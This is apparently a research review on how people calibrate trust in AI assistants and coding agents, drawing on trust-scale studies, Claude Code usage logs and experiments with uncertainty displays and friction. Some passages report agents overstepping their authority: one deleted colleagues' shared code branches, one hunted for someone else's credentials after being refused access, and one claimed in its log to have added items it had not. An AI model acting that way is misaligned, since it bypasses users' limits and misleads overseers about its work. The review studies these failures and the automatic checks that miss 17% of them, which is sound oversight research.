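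Questionnaires for measuring trust also vary. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports that Kohn and colleagues found 30 different scales, but that researchers most often made up their own measures, many of which were a single question. Researchers who use an established scale may also change it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines how researchers have used Jian and colleagues' questionnaire, warns that altering its parts can easily undo its validation.

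Some recent studies try to measure calibration directly. Ventura and colleagues showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each one, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers measured the gap between these ratings and the system's actual performance. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. Telling people about the system's limitations changed their ratings of individual cases somewhat, but had no reliable effect on their TAIS scores after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

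Ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy correlated at .87 to .93, so participants barely distinguished the three. This challenges any theory that depends on those distinctions, although a one-off judgement of a skin lesion gives people little reason to think about motives.

The distance between trust and performance is also hard to interpret. The average TAIS answer was about 3.9 on a 5-point scale, which Ventura and colleagues converted to 0.73 and compared with measures such as accuracy. But someone can mostly agree with statements about trust without expecting the system to be right 73% of the time. The result also depends on how performance is measured. Suppose a system says "melanoma" 10 times and is right 8 times, but misses 8 of the 16 melanomas it sees. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%, so a trust rating of 70 is too low if compared with precision but too high if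 compared with recall.

Participants saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 6% of the variation in trust ratings but about 31% of the variation in the distance between those ratings and the system's performance. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. A simpler explanation is that the distance changes with the system's accuracy even if nobody notices that accuracy. If everyone gave a rating of 70, the distance would be 0 for people whose system was 70% accurate and 20 for people whose system was 50% accurate.

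Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, avoid ratings altogether. They define the trust calibration distance after a series of decisions as the reward a team has lost:

*T = |G − g|*

*G* is the total reward from the best possible decisions and *g* is the reward the team got. With one point for each right answer, *T* is 18 for User A and 32 for User B. This ranks the users correctly, but it counts every lost point as a trust error. On 6 of A's 18 mistakes, she and the assistant had both given the wrong answer, so trusting either more wouldn't have helped. By Guo and colleagues' benchmark, she could have expected to avoid only 4 of the 18. Henrique and Santos acknowledge that they use reliance as a stand-in for trust and don't measure anyone's state of mind.

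Goroza and colleagues plan to measure trust, reliance and capability together in a game. Players will sort shapes on a conveyor belt and can hand any share to a robot called Otto, which can keep up with 20%, 50% or 80% of them. Every 20 shapes, players will say how much they trust Otto. This would allow direct comparisons between attitude and behaviour, but equal percentages needn't mean good reliance. The game sets a pace at which each player can sort about 80% of the shapes alone. If Otto can manage 50%, handing over any share between 20% and 50% should get everything sorted, so handing over 25% wouldn't be under-reliance.

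In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) look for score ranges on the Human-Computer Trust Scale that researchers could use as a guide. The scale's nine items cover competence, benevolence, perceived risk and structural assurance, which is the belief that laws and contracts protect the user. In surveys with 938 responses about facial recognition and biometric payments, the researchers matched scores to phrases such as "I mostly trust it". They suggest that moderate to high trust is usually best and that complete trust may be a warning sign. The ranges help put a score into words, but they can't show whether trust is calibrated, because the researchers didn't compare scores with how the systems performed. For example, a moderate score would still reflect too much trust if the system were nearly always wrong.

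### When the assistant has discretion

These methods are less certain when an assistant chooses among several acceptable options. When it books the £145 hotel, a researcher can measure over-reliance only by scoring the booking on how well it serves the user, not just on whether it follows her instructions. Guo and colleagues' formulas work with either scoring rule, but scoring by the user's interests requires a record of the hotels the assistant did not choose.

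Researchers could measure trust in an assistant's integrity by asking users for estimates that can be checked against an audit. In the audit imagined earlier, commissions changed the assistant's choice in about 250 of 1,000 bookings, or about 25 in every 100. Researchers could ask users how many bookings in 100 they think commissions would change. Someone who says 5 trusts the assistant too much on this point, and someone who says 60 trusts it too little. Researchers have no such figure to compare with a rating of 5 out of 7 for "The system has integrity."

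Some tasks have no agreed answer, so Benk and Sokol think calibration doesn't apply to them. Nobody can mark a plan for a family weekend as simply right or wrong, but researchers can check parts of it, such as whether the hotel has a lift and the plan stays within budget. For the rest, the user could write down what matters to her before she sees any plan, and several people could then independently judge how well the plan reflects her list. If the judges disagree widely, a figure for over-reliance on that plan would mean little.

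The user has to write the list first because, as Benk and Sokol point out, an assistant can change what she wants. Her new preferences may be sensible, but the original list lets researchers see that they changed.

### Measuring a pair over time

A relational account requires measuring how the user and the assistant respond to each other, and a single questionnaire at the end can't do that. Porter and Fealing gave people the TOAST trust questionnaire three times. Trust fell significantly after the decisions about groups of pictures, even among people whose version of Helper was right 90% of the time. People took about 15 decisions on average to settle into a steady level of reliance, so users may never reach one if their assistant changes with every update.

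Repeatedly asking people about their trust interrupts them and may change how they feel about a system. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* therefore offers a three-item version of Jian and colleagues' scale, which predicted people's intentions in much the same way as the full scale. Three items are enough to follow the level of trust over many jobs, but not to show why it changed.

One useful measure of temporal specificity would be the delay between a change in the assistant and a change in its user. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong bookings from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5. One user starts checking again after 2 bookings and another after 20. On average, the first lets through fewer than one wrong booking in that time and the second about four. Their average trust ratings over a year could still be almost the same, so those ratings could hide the difference.

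Researchers would also need a record of how each misunderstanding arose and ended. After the user in the Edinburgh example writes "Dad's coming too", they could count the steps until the plan includes a wheelchair space, and note who raised the need for it and whether anyone had already paid for something unsuitable. Two user-assistant pairs might choose the same hotel, with equally satisfied users, even though one assistant asked about access at once and the other pair's user found out by ringing the hotel. Ratings against the responsivity criteria would be more convincing with this record, since Yang's participants didn't rate an assistant that had changed their letter as any more inclined to question them than one that hadn't.

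The record should also cover how often the assistant accepts what the user tells it and how often it asks her to confirm. If she checks its work less when it asks more, either could be causing the other. Researchers could test this by having the assistant ask for confirmation on randomly chosen bookings and measuring how carefully she checks the next one. Approval logs from deployed agents contain some of this information, but an approval doesn't show whether the user read what she was approving.

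## How does users' checking change when assistants act on their own?

A user can read an assistant's answer before she acts on it. But when she asks the assistant to arrange her weekend in Edinburgh for a wedding, it compares trains, fills in forms, pays and emails her cousin, and each action depends on earlier ones. If it gets the wedding date wrong at the start, it may choose a good train and hotel but book them for the wrong weekend. She can't unsend the email or get a refund for a non-refundable ticket, and she will probably see only some of the steps and a summary of the rest.

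Long chains of actions also turn small error rates into large ones. If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *r*, and the errors are independent, then:

*chance that every step succeeds = rⁿ*

If each of a job's 50 steps is 99% reliable, the chance of completing the whole job without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so about four jobs in ten contain at least one error. A user who has watched single steps and correctly concluded that each is 99% reliable may therefore greatly overestimate how reliable the assistant is over a whole job. For 95% of such jobs to be error-free, each step would have to be about 99.9% reliable.

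Real jobs are more complicated than this. An assistant that notices and corrects half of its own errors would finish about 78% of the jobs with no errors left. Errors also tend to cluster. A broken website can spoil ten steps of one job and none of the next, so more jobs are free of errors than if errors were spread evenly. And many errors don't matter, because the user can undo them.

Few actions by agents seem to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its Claude models, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and couldn't always tell real ones from tests. But if irreversible actions occurred at that rate in every kind of job, a job of 50 actions would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least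 one.

### What Anthropic's logs show

Anthropic used logs from Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, to study how people supervise an agent. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval, and they can interrupt it at any time. In the study, a "turn" runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026.

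People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. As a group, experienced users therefore approved individual actions less often but stopped the agent more often.

Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Users who approve each action can refuse it beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, whereas those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. The news site The Decoder played down the change, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about nine in ten turns run without interrupting.

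### Better supervision, complacency or different people?

If experienced users have learned where an agent tends to go wrong, they should approve fewer individual steps and interrupt at better moments. The rise in interruptions fits this reading, but not every interruption is a correction. In a sample of 500,000, users stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had already got enough help to carry on alone. If those shares are the same at every level of experience, corrections rose from about 1.6% of turns to about 2.9%, a small increase compared with the loss of step-by-step approval.

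The human-automation view suggests a less flattering reading, since people watch a trusted machine less and so miss faults that might have lowered their trust. Rising interruptions don't rule this out. A user who has stopped reading each request can interrupt only when she happens to notice a mistake, and the mistakes she notices may not be the ones that matter. For example, an agent that hangs for ten minutes is easier to notice than one that quietly deletes the wrong file.

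Users' trust may not have changed much. New users start with manual approval because it is the default, and some may take a while to find the setting they wanted from the start. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions.

The people who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions took an average of nearly five a day, weekends included. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people sign up, and 200 always use auto-approval while 800 never do. If 60 of the 200 and 80 of the 800 reach 750 sessions, auto-approval accounts for 43% of sessions among those who reach 750, although no one has changed their habits. To separate this effect of who stays from learning, researchers would have to follow the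 same people over time and compare each person's later sessions with their earlier ones.

My guess is that all three contribute, but we can't tell from the data how much each does. We also can't tell from the logs whether users' trust was warranted, because they record that someone let an action through but not whether it was the right action.

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with warranted trust, but Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, the staff work for the company that makes the tool, and an average can hide the few sessions in which someone should have stepped in and didn't. Software is also unusually easy to check because people can run it to see whether it works,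 whereas they can't test a holiday plan before they travel.

### Approving actions and approving plans

Writers on AI agents often cite Anthropic's figure that people approve more than 90% of what an agent asks to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts and attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, repeat the 93%, and Mitchell and colleagues cite the same post on fatigue, so neither adds independent evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Neither post gives the number of prompts or users behind its percentage, so the difference is not evidence that people have become more careless. Both posts also present a feature that replaces most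 prompts with an automatic check, which gives the company a reason to stress how badly prompts work.

A high approval rate isn't careless in itself, since most requests are probably harmless. What matters is which ones a user refuses.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the prompt on the screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

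The testers' own files were not at risk, and people might well read more carefully if their company's database were. Anthropic was also comparing people with a product it was about to make the default. Low stakes don't explain the drop from 17% to 5% as easily, since the stakes were just as low at the start, although people who click through prompts quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even if people at work caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers, they would still approve more than half of them.

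The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent is about to do, and it arrives while users can still easily change course. A request to run one command may mean little to someone who can't see how it fits into the larger task.

Users may reject a good plan, though, because they prefer another approach or have thought of something they forgot to mention. The comparison therefore shows only that people don't approve everything an agent shows them, not that they are 13 times better at catching errors in plans. A good plan can also go wrong in execution, but Mitchell and colleagues describe interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

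Users who switch to auto-approval can interrupt more often yet step in less overall, because they no longer refuse individual actions. Suppose a user works through 100 turns with ten requests in each. If she approves actions one by one, refuses 3% of them and interrupts 5% of turns, she steps in 35 times. If she switches to auto-approval and interrupts 9% of turns, she steps in nine times, though those nine may be the interventions that matter.

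### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who work with software about how they make these decisions, and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

These answers come from volunteers describing their own habits, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. The answers still show respondents distinguishing between requests more than a 97% approval rate would suggest. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they checked more closely when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read files than change them. In Lee and See's terms, their trust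 had some functional specificity.

The interviewees' attention also depended on things unrelated to the agent. One who had three hours to deliver a piece of work said they would read nothing and just test the result and ship it. Another let the agent run and hoped for the best. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust in the agent. Lee and See separated trust from reliance and warned against confusing the two. Their warning also applies to Anthropic's logs. The company says the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but growing boredom might produce the same rise.

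Users who trusted an agent didn't always believe it was doing what it claimed, either. One interviewee, who couldn't easily follow which files the agent had opened, said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to." In the survey, 62.6% of respondents had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. Another interviewee said that when an agent hands work to other agents, people can't tell what instructions those agents are following.

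### Checking the work afterwards

A user who doesn't want to watch every step can let the assistant work and check what it did later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. It reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company, with eight people taking part in both of the first two.

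In the first study, people gave the agent three jobs at once and could step in whenever they liked. One job was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. In another job, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. The participant read the log and believed it, but the basket held only two items.

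The second study asked people to judge finished work using different kinds of summary. A flowchart of the agent's steps helped least. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with it, compared with 65% when they had a list of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The tasks weren't matched between the summaries, so the gap may be partly luck. But the participants' explanations suggest a reason for it. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's approach was reasonable. A reasonable approach can still contain an error, as when a colleague follows the right procedure but copies down the wrong number.

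The final study compared the ordinary display with a new one built around that list. People who correctly spotted a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. They also judged 77% of answers correctly (37 of 48), up from 73% (35 of 48). The published averages imply that none of this small gain came from catching more errors, since people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. For the 11 they missed, their confidence in their mistaken judgements was higher with the new display, rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

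The new display made checking quicker and more pleasant, but it also made people more confident in wrong answers. The study had 12 participants, so these estimates are very uncertain. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about any claim that people supervise better because they feel better informed.

Some of the errors were also hard to define. Three people who noticed the aquarium problem each wanted to calculate the saving differently, because the daily price varied. Others changed their request once they saw what the agent had found. This is hard to fit into the human-automation view, which requires a fixed task to judge the machine against. It is expected under the relational view, in which part of a user's checking is deciding what counts as correct.

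### Trust that follows the user to the next task

A job like the Edinburgh trip mixes several kinds of work, and an assistant that is good at one may be poor at another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people judge an AI separately on each kind of task. They had 240 Americans work through three tasks with what appeared to be one AI system. Its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

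People carried their opinion of the AI from one task into the next. For every 10 points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Two users who finished the travel task with estimates of 90% and 50% would therefore start the grammar task about 12 to 16 points apart, although the AI was equally bad at grammar for both. Biswas and colleagues treat starting completely fresh as the rational choice. That seems too strict, because the same system did all three tasks and its record on one is some evidence about the others. But it was poor evidence here, and users who carried over a high estimate from the picture questions then found that the AI did worse than they expected.

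Within a task, people learned in the right direction but slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. On trial *t*, her estimate should change by:

*change = (outcome − current estimate) ÷ (n₀ + t)*

The outcome is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *n₀* is the number of imagined past trials that her starting estimate counts for. Someone who starts at 80% with an *n₀* of 9 should drop 8 points if the first answer is wrong. The participants moved about half as far as the formula prescribes, so she would drop only about 4 points.

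These participants saw the right answer after every trial. A user who has an assistant arrange a trip may learn of a mistake late or never, so she will probably revise her opinion of the assistant even more slowly and delegate many more tasks in the meantime.

People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy had the most influence on whether they delegated. The paper is inconsistent about self-confidence. According to its abstract, self-confident people delegated less even when their beliefs about the AI were the same, but according to its introduction, self-confidence didn't predict delegation once those beliefs were taken into account. Only the abstract's version matches what John Lee found among plant operators.

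### Doing the job and keeping to it

The mistakes discussed so far have mostly involved getting something wrong, but an agent can also competently do something nobody asked it to do. Anthropic gives examples of this based on its own incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and it began deleting copies that colleagues shared. Another agent was refused access to a system and began searching files for somebody's credentials that might work.

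The human-human view explains this kind of failure best because it treats integrity as separate from ability. An agent's record of successful jobs is evidence of its ability, but may be very weak evidence of what it will do when a restriction blocks its task. A user who lets it run unsupervised because its work has been good is treating evidence of ability as evidence of integrity.

Even software built for the purpose has trouble determining exactly where an agent's authority ends. Anthropic tested its automatic check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the check let 17% of the actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it, for example by treating a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history.

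People find this hard too. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automatic reviewer. Most of the overreaching actions that went ahead had a person's explicit approval, so approval in such cases is weak evidence that the agent did only what the person wanted.

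Refusals can also be ambiguous. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A user who rejects a command may be objecting to that method or to the whole task, and the agent has to work out which.

This problem arises between the user and the agent, so it belongs to the relational view, as does the question of who stops the work when something is unclear. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. Some of the checking had therefore passed from the user to the agent. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together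 determine how much autonomy an agent has, which is close to what Chiou and Lee would say. It also warns that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments, in which case the absence of a question is weak evidence that the work is going well.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which they see as a deeper problem than tired people clicking "approve". In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about what is going on, yet she must take over in the rare, difficult cases that most require both practice and knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with AI agents. A developer who no longer writes code gradually loses the skill she needs to judge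 it, and one who starts out with an agent may never acquire that skill. Developers also have to pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that produces more material than they can read.

Mitchell and colleagues consider several objections. One is that people might adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for its user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it goes along. They agree that better records and explanations might help, but point out that reading an explanation critically takes the same skills that are in decline. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gives this reply some support, since a clearer display mainly made people more confident. Another objection is that better training of agents will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that such training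 itself relies on human judgements of what the system did.

The argument is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues conflate fatigue with loss of skill, which the evidence distinguishes. Fatigue sets in within a session and passes with rest. The testers who caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts hadn't forgotten what a dangerous command looks like. Loss of skill takes months and is harder to reverse. Their evidence for it comes mainly from research on older automation and early findings about people who use language models for other work, such as writing essays. They report no study that tests whether people who supervise agents get worse at it over time. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often doesn't settle this either, because it doesn't show how well those users step in.

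Researchers could test whether using agents weakens developers' ability to check code. They could give some developers agents for a year, have others write their own code, and then ask both groups to find planted errors when rested. If the developers with agents did worse, fatigue couldn't explain it. It would matter whether they did worse at spotting errors or only at fixing them, because a supervisor who can't fix an error can still manage if she can call on someone who can.

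Mitchell and colleagues also describe how users and agents could make each other worse. Developers treat users' approvals as a sign that an agent has done well, and may train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents whose plans are short, confident and easy to skim, and those plans will give the next users less reason to look closely. No one has yet shown this happening with agents, but people told Salerno and colleagues that they approved requests because they were in a hurry, which is the first step. A developer who counts those approvals as satisfaction would be training on them.

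## What should designers build?

Suppose a user gives an assistant access to her calendar and her bank card. She asks it to find an evening when six relatives are free for her mother's 70th birthday dinner, book a restaurant, and buy a present for under £100. Each of the three views would lead designers to add something different to this assistant.

| View | For the calendar | For purchases |
|---|---|---|
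| Human-automation | Shows how often it has put an event on the wrong day | Shows, as a separate figure, how often it has bought the wrong thing |
| Human-human | Tells her promptly when it has double-booked someone, and fixes it | Ignores sellers' commissions, or says which sellers pay them |
| Relational | Asks whether lunch would do when no evening suits everyone | Lets her take over the choice of present halfway through without losing the shortlist |

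A designer could build all six, but each takes up some of the user's attention. Some features that sound just as sensible have also done badly in experiments.

### Telling users how reliable an assistant is

Decades ago, Muir recommended giving operators data on how competent the automation was, plenty of practice with it, and the freedom to decide which functions to hand over (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015, *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*).

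Abbass and colleagues summarise experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people new to an automated aid tended to rely on it too much, but relied on it too little after working with it. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own eliminated this under-reliance, even though people never saw the aid's individual decisions. Feedback helped when the aid was better than the person, so the result doesn't show that feedback would stop people from relying too much on a poor aid.

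Describing an assistant's limitations seems to have less effect. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, some participants saw no examples beforehand, while others saw high-confidence predictions, low-confidence predictions, or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Only this last disclosure reliably affected calibration, and only in ratings of individual cases.

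Participants in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments learned how well the aid was doing as they went along, but Ventura and colleagues never told theirs the true diagnoses. People who never learn the outcomes have little to calibrate their trust with. The birthday assistant's user will soon find out if a relative turns up on the wrong evening, but she may never learn that the present was £20 cheaper elsewhere. The designer would have to create feedback on purchases, perhaps by checking a random sample each month against what else was on sale.

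Separate figures for each function also need enough cases to be reliable. If the assistant has made 40 purchases for a user and got 2 wrong, its observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. Pooling many users' records would give a more precise estimate, but one less relevant to somebody with unusual tastes.

A general warning is easier to provide. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that warning people about the risks of using language models for health information lowered every aspect of trust it measured. People's confidence in deciding when to use the models hardly differed, at 3.85 out of 5 with a warning and 3.97 without. The warnings may still have improved those decisions without people noticing, since confidence doesn't measure skill. But lower trust is an improvement only for people who trusted the models too much to begin with.

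### Showing uncertainty in a particular answer

An assistant could instead tell the user how sure it is of each answer, which ought to improve resolution. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found in a study of 404 people that starting answers with the phrase in its title made people less confident in a system and less likely to agree with it. A later review of the study reports that the phrase reduced reliance on wrong answers, and that an impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective.

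Showing users how confident an AI is doesn't always improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. It also describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, as they should, but made no better decisions. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing that it was unsure didn't help them. The birthday assistant may be unsure whether a restaurant can cater for a nut allergy, and its user won't know either, so a button to ring the restaurant would help her more than a confidence score.

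Hedges probably help most when they vary with the chance of an error. The psychologist Mark Steyvers, quoted by UC Irvine (2025), says that matching a language model's wording to its confidence made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the same research, longer explanations made people more confident even when they were no more accurate, so explaining uncertainty at length may undo some of the benefit.

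More detailed uncertainty displays can have odd effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

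The shaded words made people agree with the model more. The single score and the diagram didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided, as if the scores were a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Benk and Sokol cite Ojewale and colleagues (2026), whose title for their article on visual uncertainty cues, *More is not better*, also fits this result.

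The shading reflected how likely the model was to produce each word, not how likely a claim was to be true. A false answer in mostly unshaded words may therefore have looked as if someone had checked it. The displays also differed in both form and detail, so a better diagram might have done better. *Evaluating the impact of uncertainty visualization on model reliance* (2024) found that, in a college admissions task, showing uncertainty in ranked categories was more likely to calibrate people's use of a model.

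Links to sources also have mixed effects. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when they do little to support the answer.

### Making users think first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Ventura and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that people rely less on wrong advice when they must give their own answer before seeing the AI's. This can also improve how well people and AI perform together, even when the AI already gives explanations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that the added step takes extra effort. For the birthday present, the assistant might ask its user what she expects to pay before showing her what it found.

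Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three gentler kinds of friction. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the US law school entrance test and to estimate how many beans were in jars shown in two photographs. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from a language model, and answered again. Some saw the advice unaltered, while others saw it with a disclaimer asking them to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer removed so that they had to work it out from the reasoning.

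These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice:

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |

Highlighting reliably reduced over-reliance, and so did leaving out the answer. Both also seem to have increased under-reliance, though those increases could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between over-reliance and under-reliance (p = .04). That was one of 36 comparisons, and the disclaimer produced no such improvement with the beans, so the result is weak evidence that a disclaimer is the best design. None of the three reliably changed overall accuracy.

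Whether such friction is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is right. If we take the table at face value, leaving out the answer prevents 19 mistakes for every 100 pieces of wrong advice and causes 8 for every 100 pieces of right advice. If *s* is the share of the advice that is right, friction pays when:

*19 × (1 − s) > 8 × s*

This is true when *s* is below about 70%. It was 50% in the experiment, but a good assistant might be right in 90% of its disagreements with its user. In 100 such disagreements, leaving out the answer would prevent about 2 mistakes and cause about 7. If following wrong advice did four times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. People might react differently to an assistant that was usually right, so these figures are only a guide. They suggest adding friction only to the kinds of work where the assistant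 often fails or where its mistakes are very harmful.

Friction can also make people ignore advice altogether. In the bean task, people who had to do the last step of the calculation themselves were less likely to move towards bad advice at all (57%, against 85% with plain advice), but also less likely to move towards good advice (67%, against 91%). They also spent far longer on the advice.

Even the people who saw plain advice had answered the question before seeing it, which Bo and colleagues acknowledge is a form of cognitive forcing. The experiment therefore can't show how much friction would help someone who asks her assistant without first trying to answer. It also lasted only about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer that appears on every answer.

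### Repairing trust after a mistake

Suppose the assistant books the birthday dinner for an evening when the user's brother is abroad, because it read his calendar in the wrong time zone. It could respond to the mistake in four ways.

| Response | What the assistant does | What the user learns about next time |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Says it is sorry about the date | Very little |
| Explanation | Says it misread the time zone | Which other events may be wrong, if the explanation is true |
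| Denial | Says the brother's calendar was out of date | Whom to ask, if the denial is true |
| Correction | Moves the dinner, rechecks her other events and shows her the results | Whether the fault affected anything else, and whether the fix works |

An apology can restore trust without improving calibration. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work. The robot fetched bricks in one and counted them in the other. After failing, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This recovered 44% of the lost trust in the first task and 38% in the second.

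Most of the recovery was on questions about interaction and communication. Ratings of the robot's competence recovered only partly, which seems sensible, since an apology isn't evidence that a robot can count bricks. The study measured the same people repeatedly, so some of the recovery may have come from the passage of time or from being asked again. Naderi and colleagues didn't compare the apology with an explanation, a denial or a correction.

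Whether such a recovery is warranted depends on what caused the mistake. Suppose a user's trust in the assistant's calendar work falls from 90 to 70 on a 100-point scale, and an apology recovers 44% of the loss, bringing it to about 79. If the assistant still gets 90% of events right and the mistake was bad luck, the apology has moved her trust closer to the assistant's actual accuracy. If an update has cut its accuracy to 70%, her trust matched that accuracy before the apology and is now too high.

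An assistant that apologises after every mistake will do so whether or not anyone has fixed the fault, so an apology shouldn't change the user's mind about whether it is fixed. But suppose the assistant rechecks ten events in front of her and gets them all right. If it is right 95% of the time when the fault is fixed and 70% of the time when it isn't, the chance of ten correct answers is 0.95¹⁰ (about 60%) with the fault fixed and 0.7¹⁰ (about 3%) without. Ten correct answers are therefore about 21 times as likely if the fault is gone, so they should make her more confident that it is. This assumes that the ten events are a fair test, which they aren't if none of them involves another time zone.

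An explanation falls between the two. It can show the user where to look for other mistakes, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that the explanations AI systems generate may not match what the systems did. The explanation is therefore more useful if she can open the record and see which time zone the assistant used.

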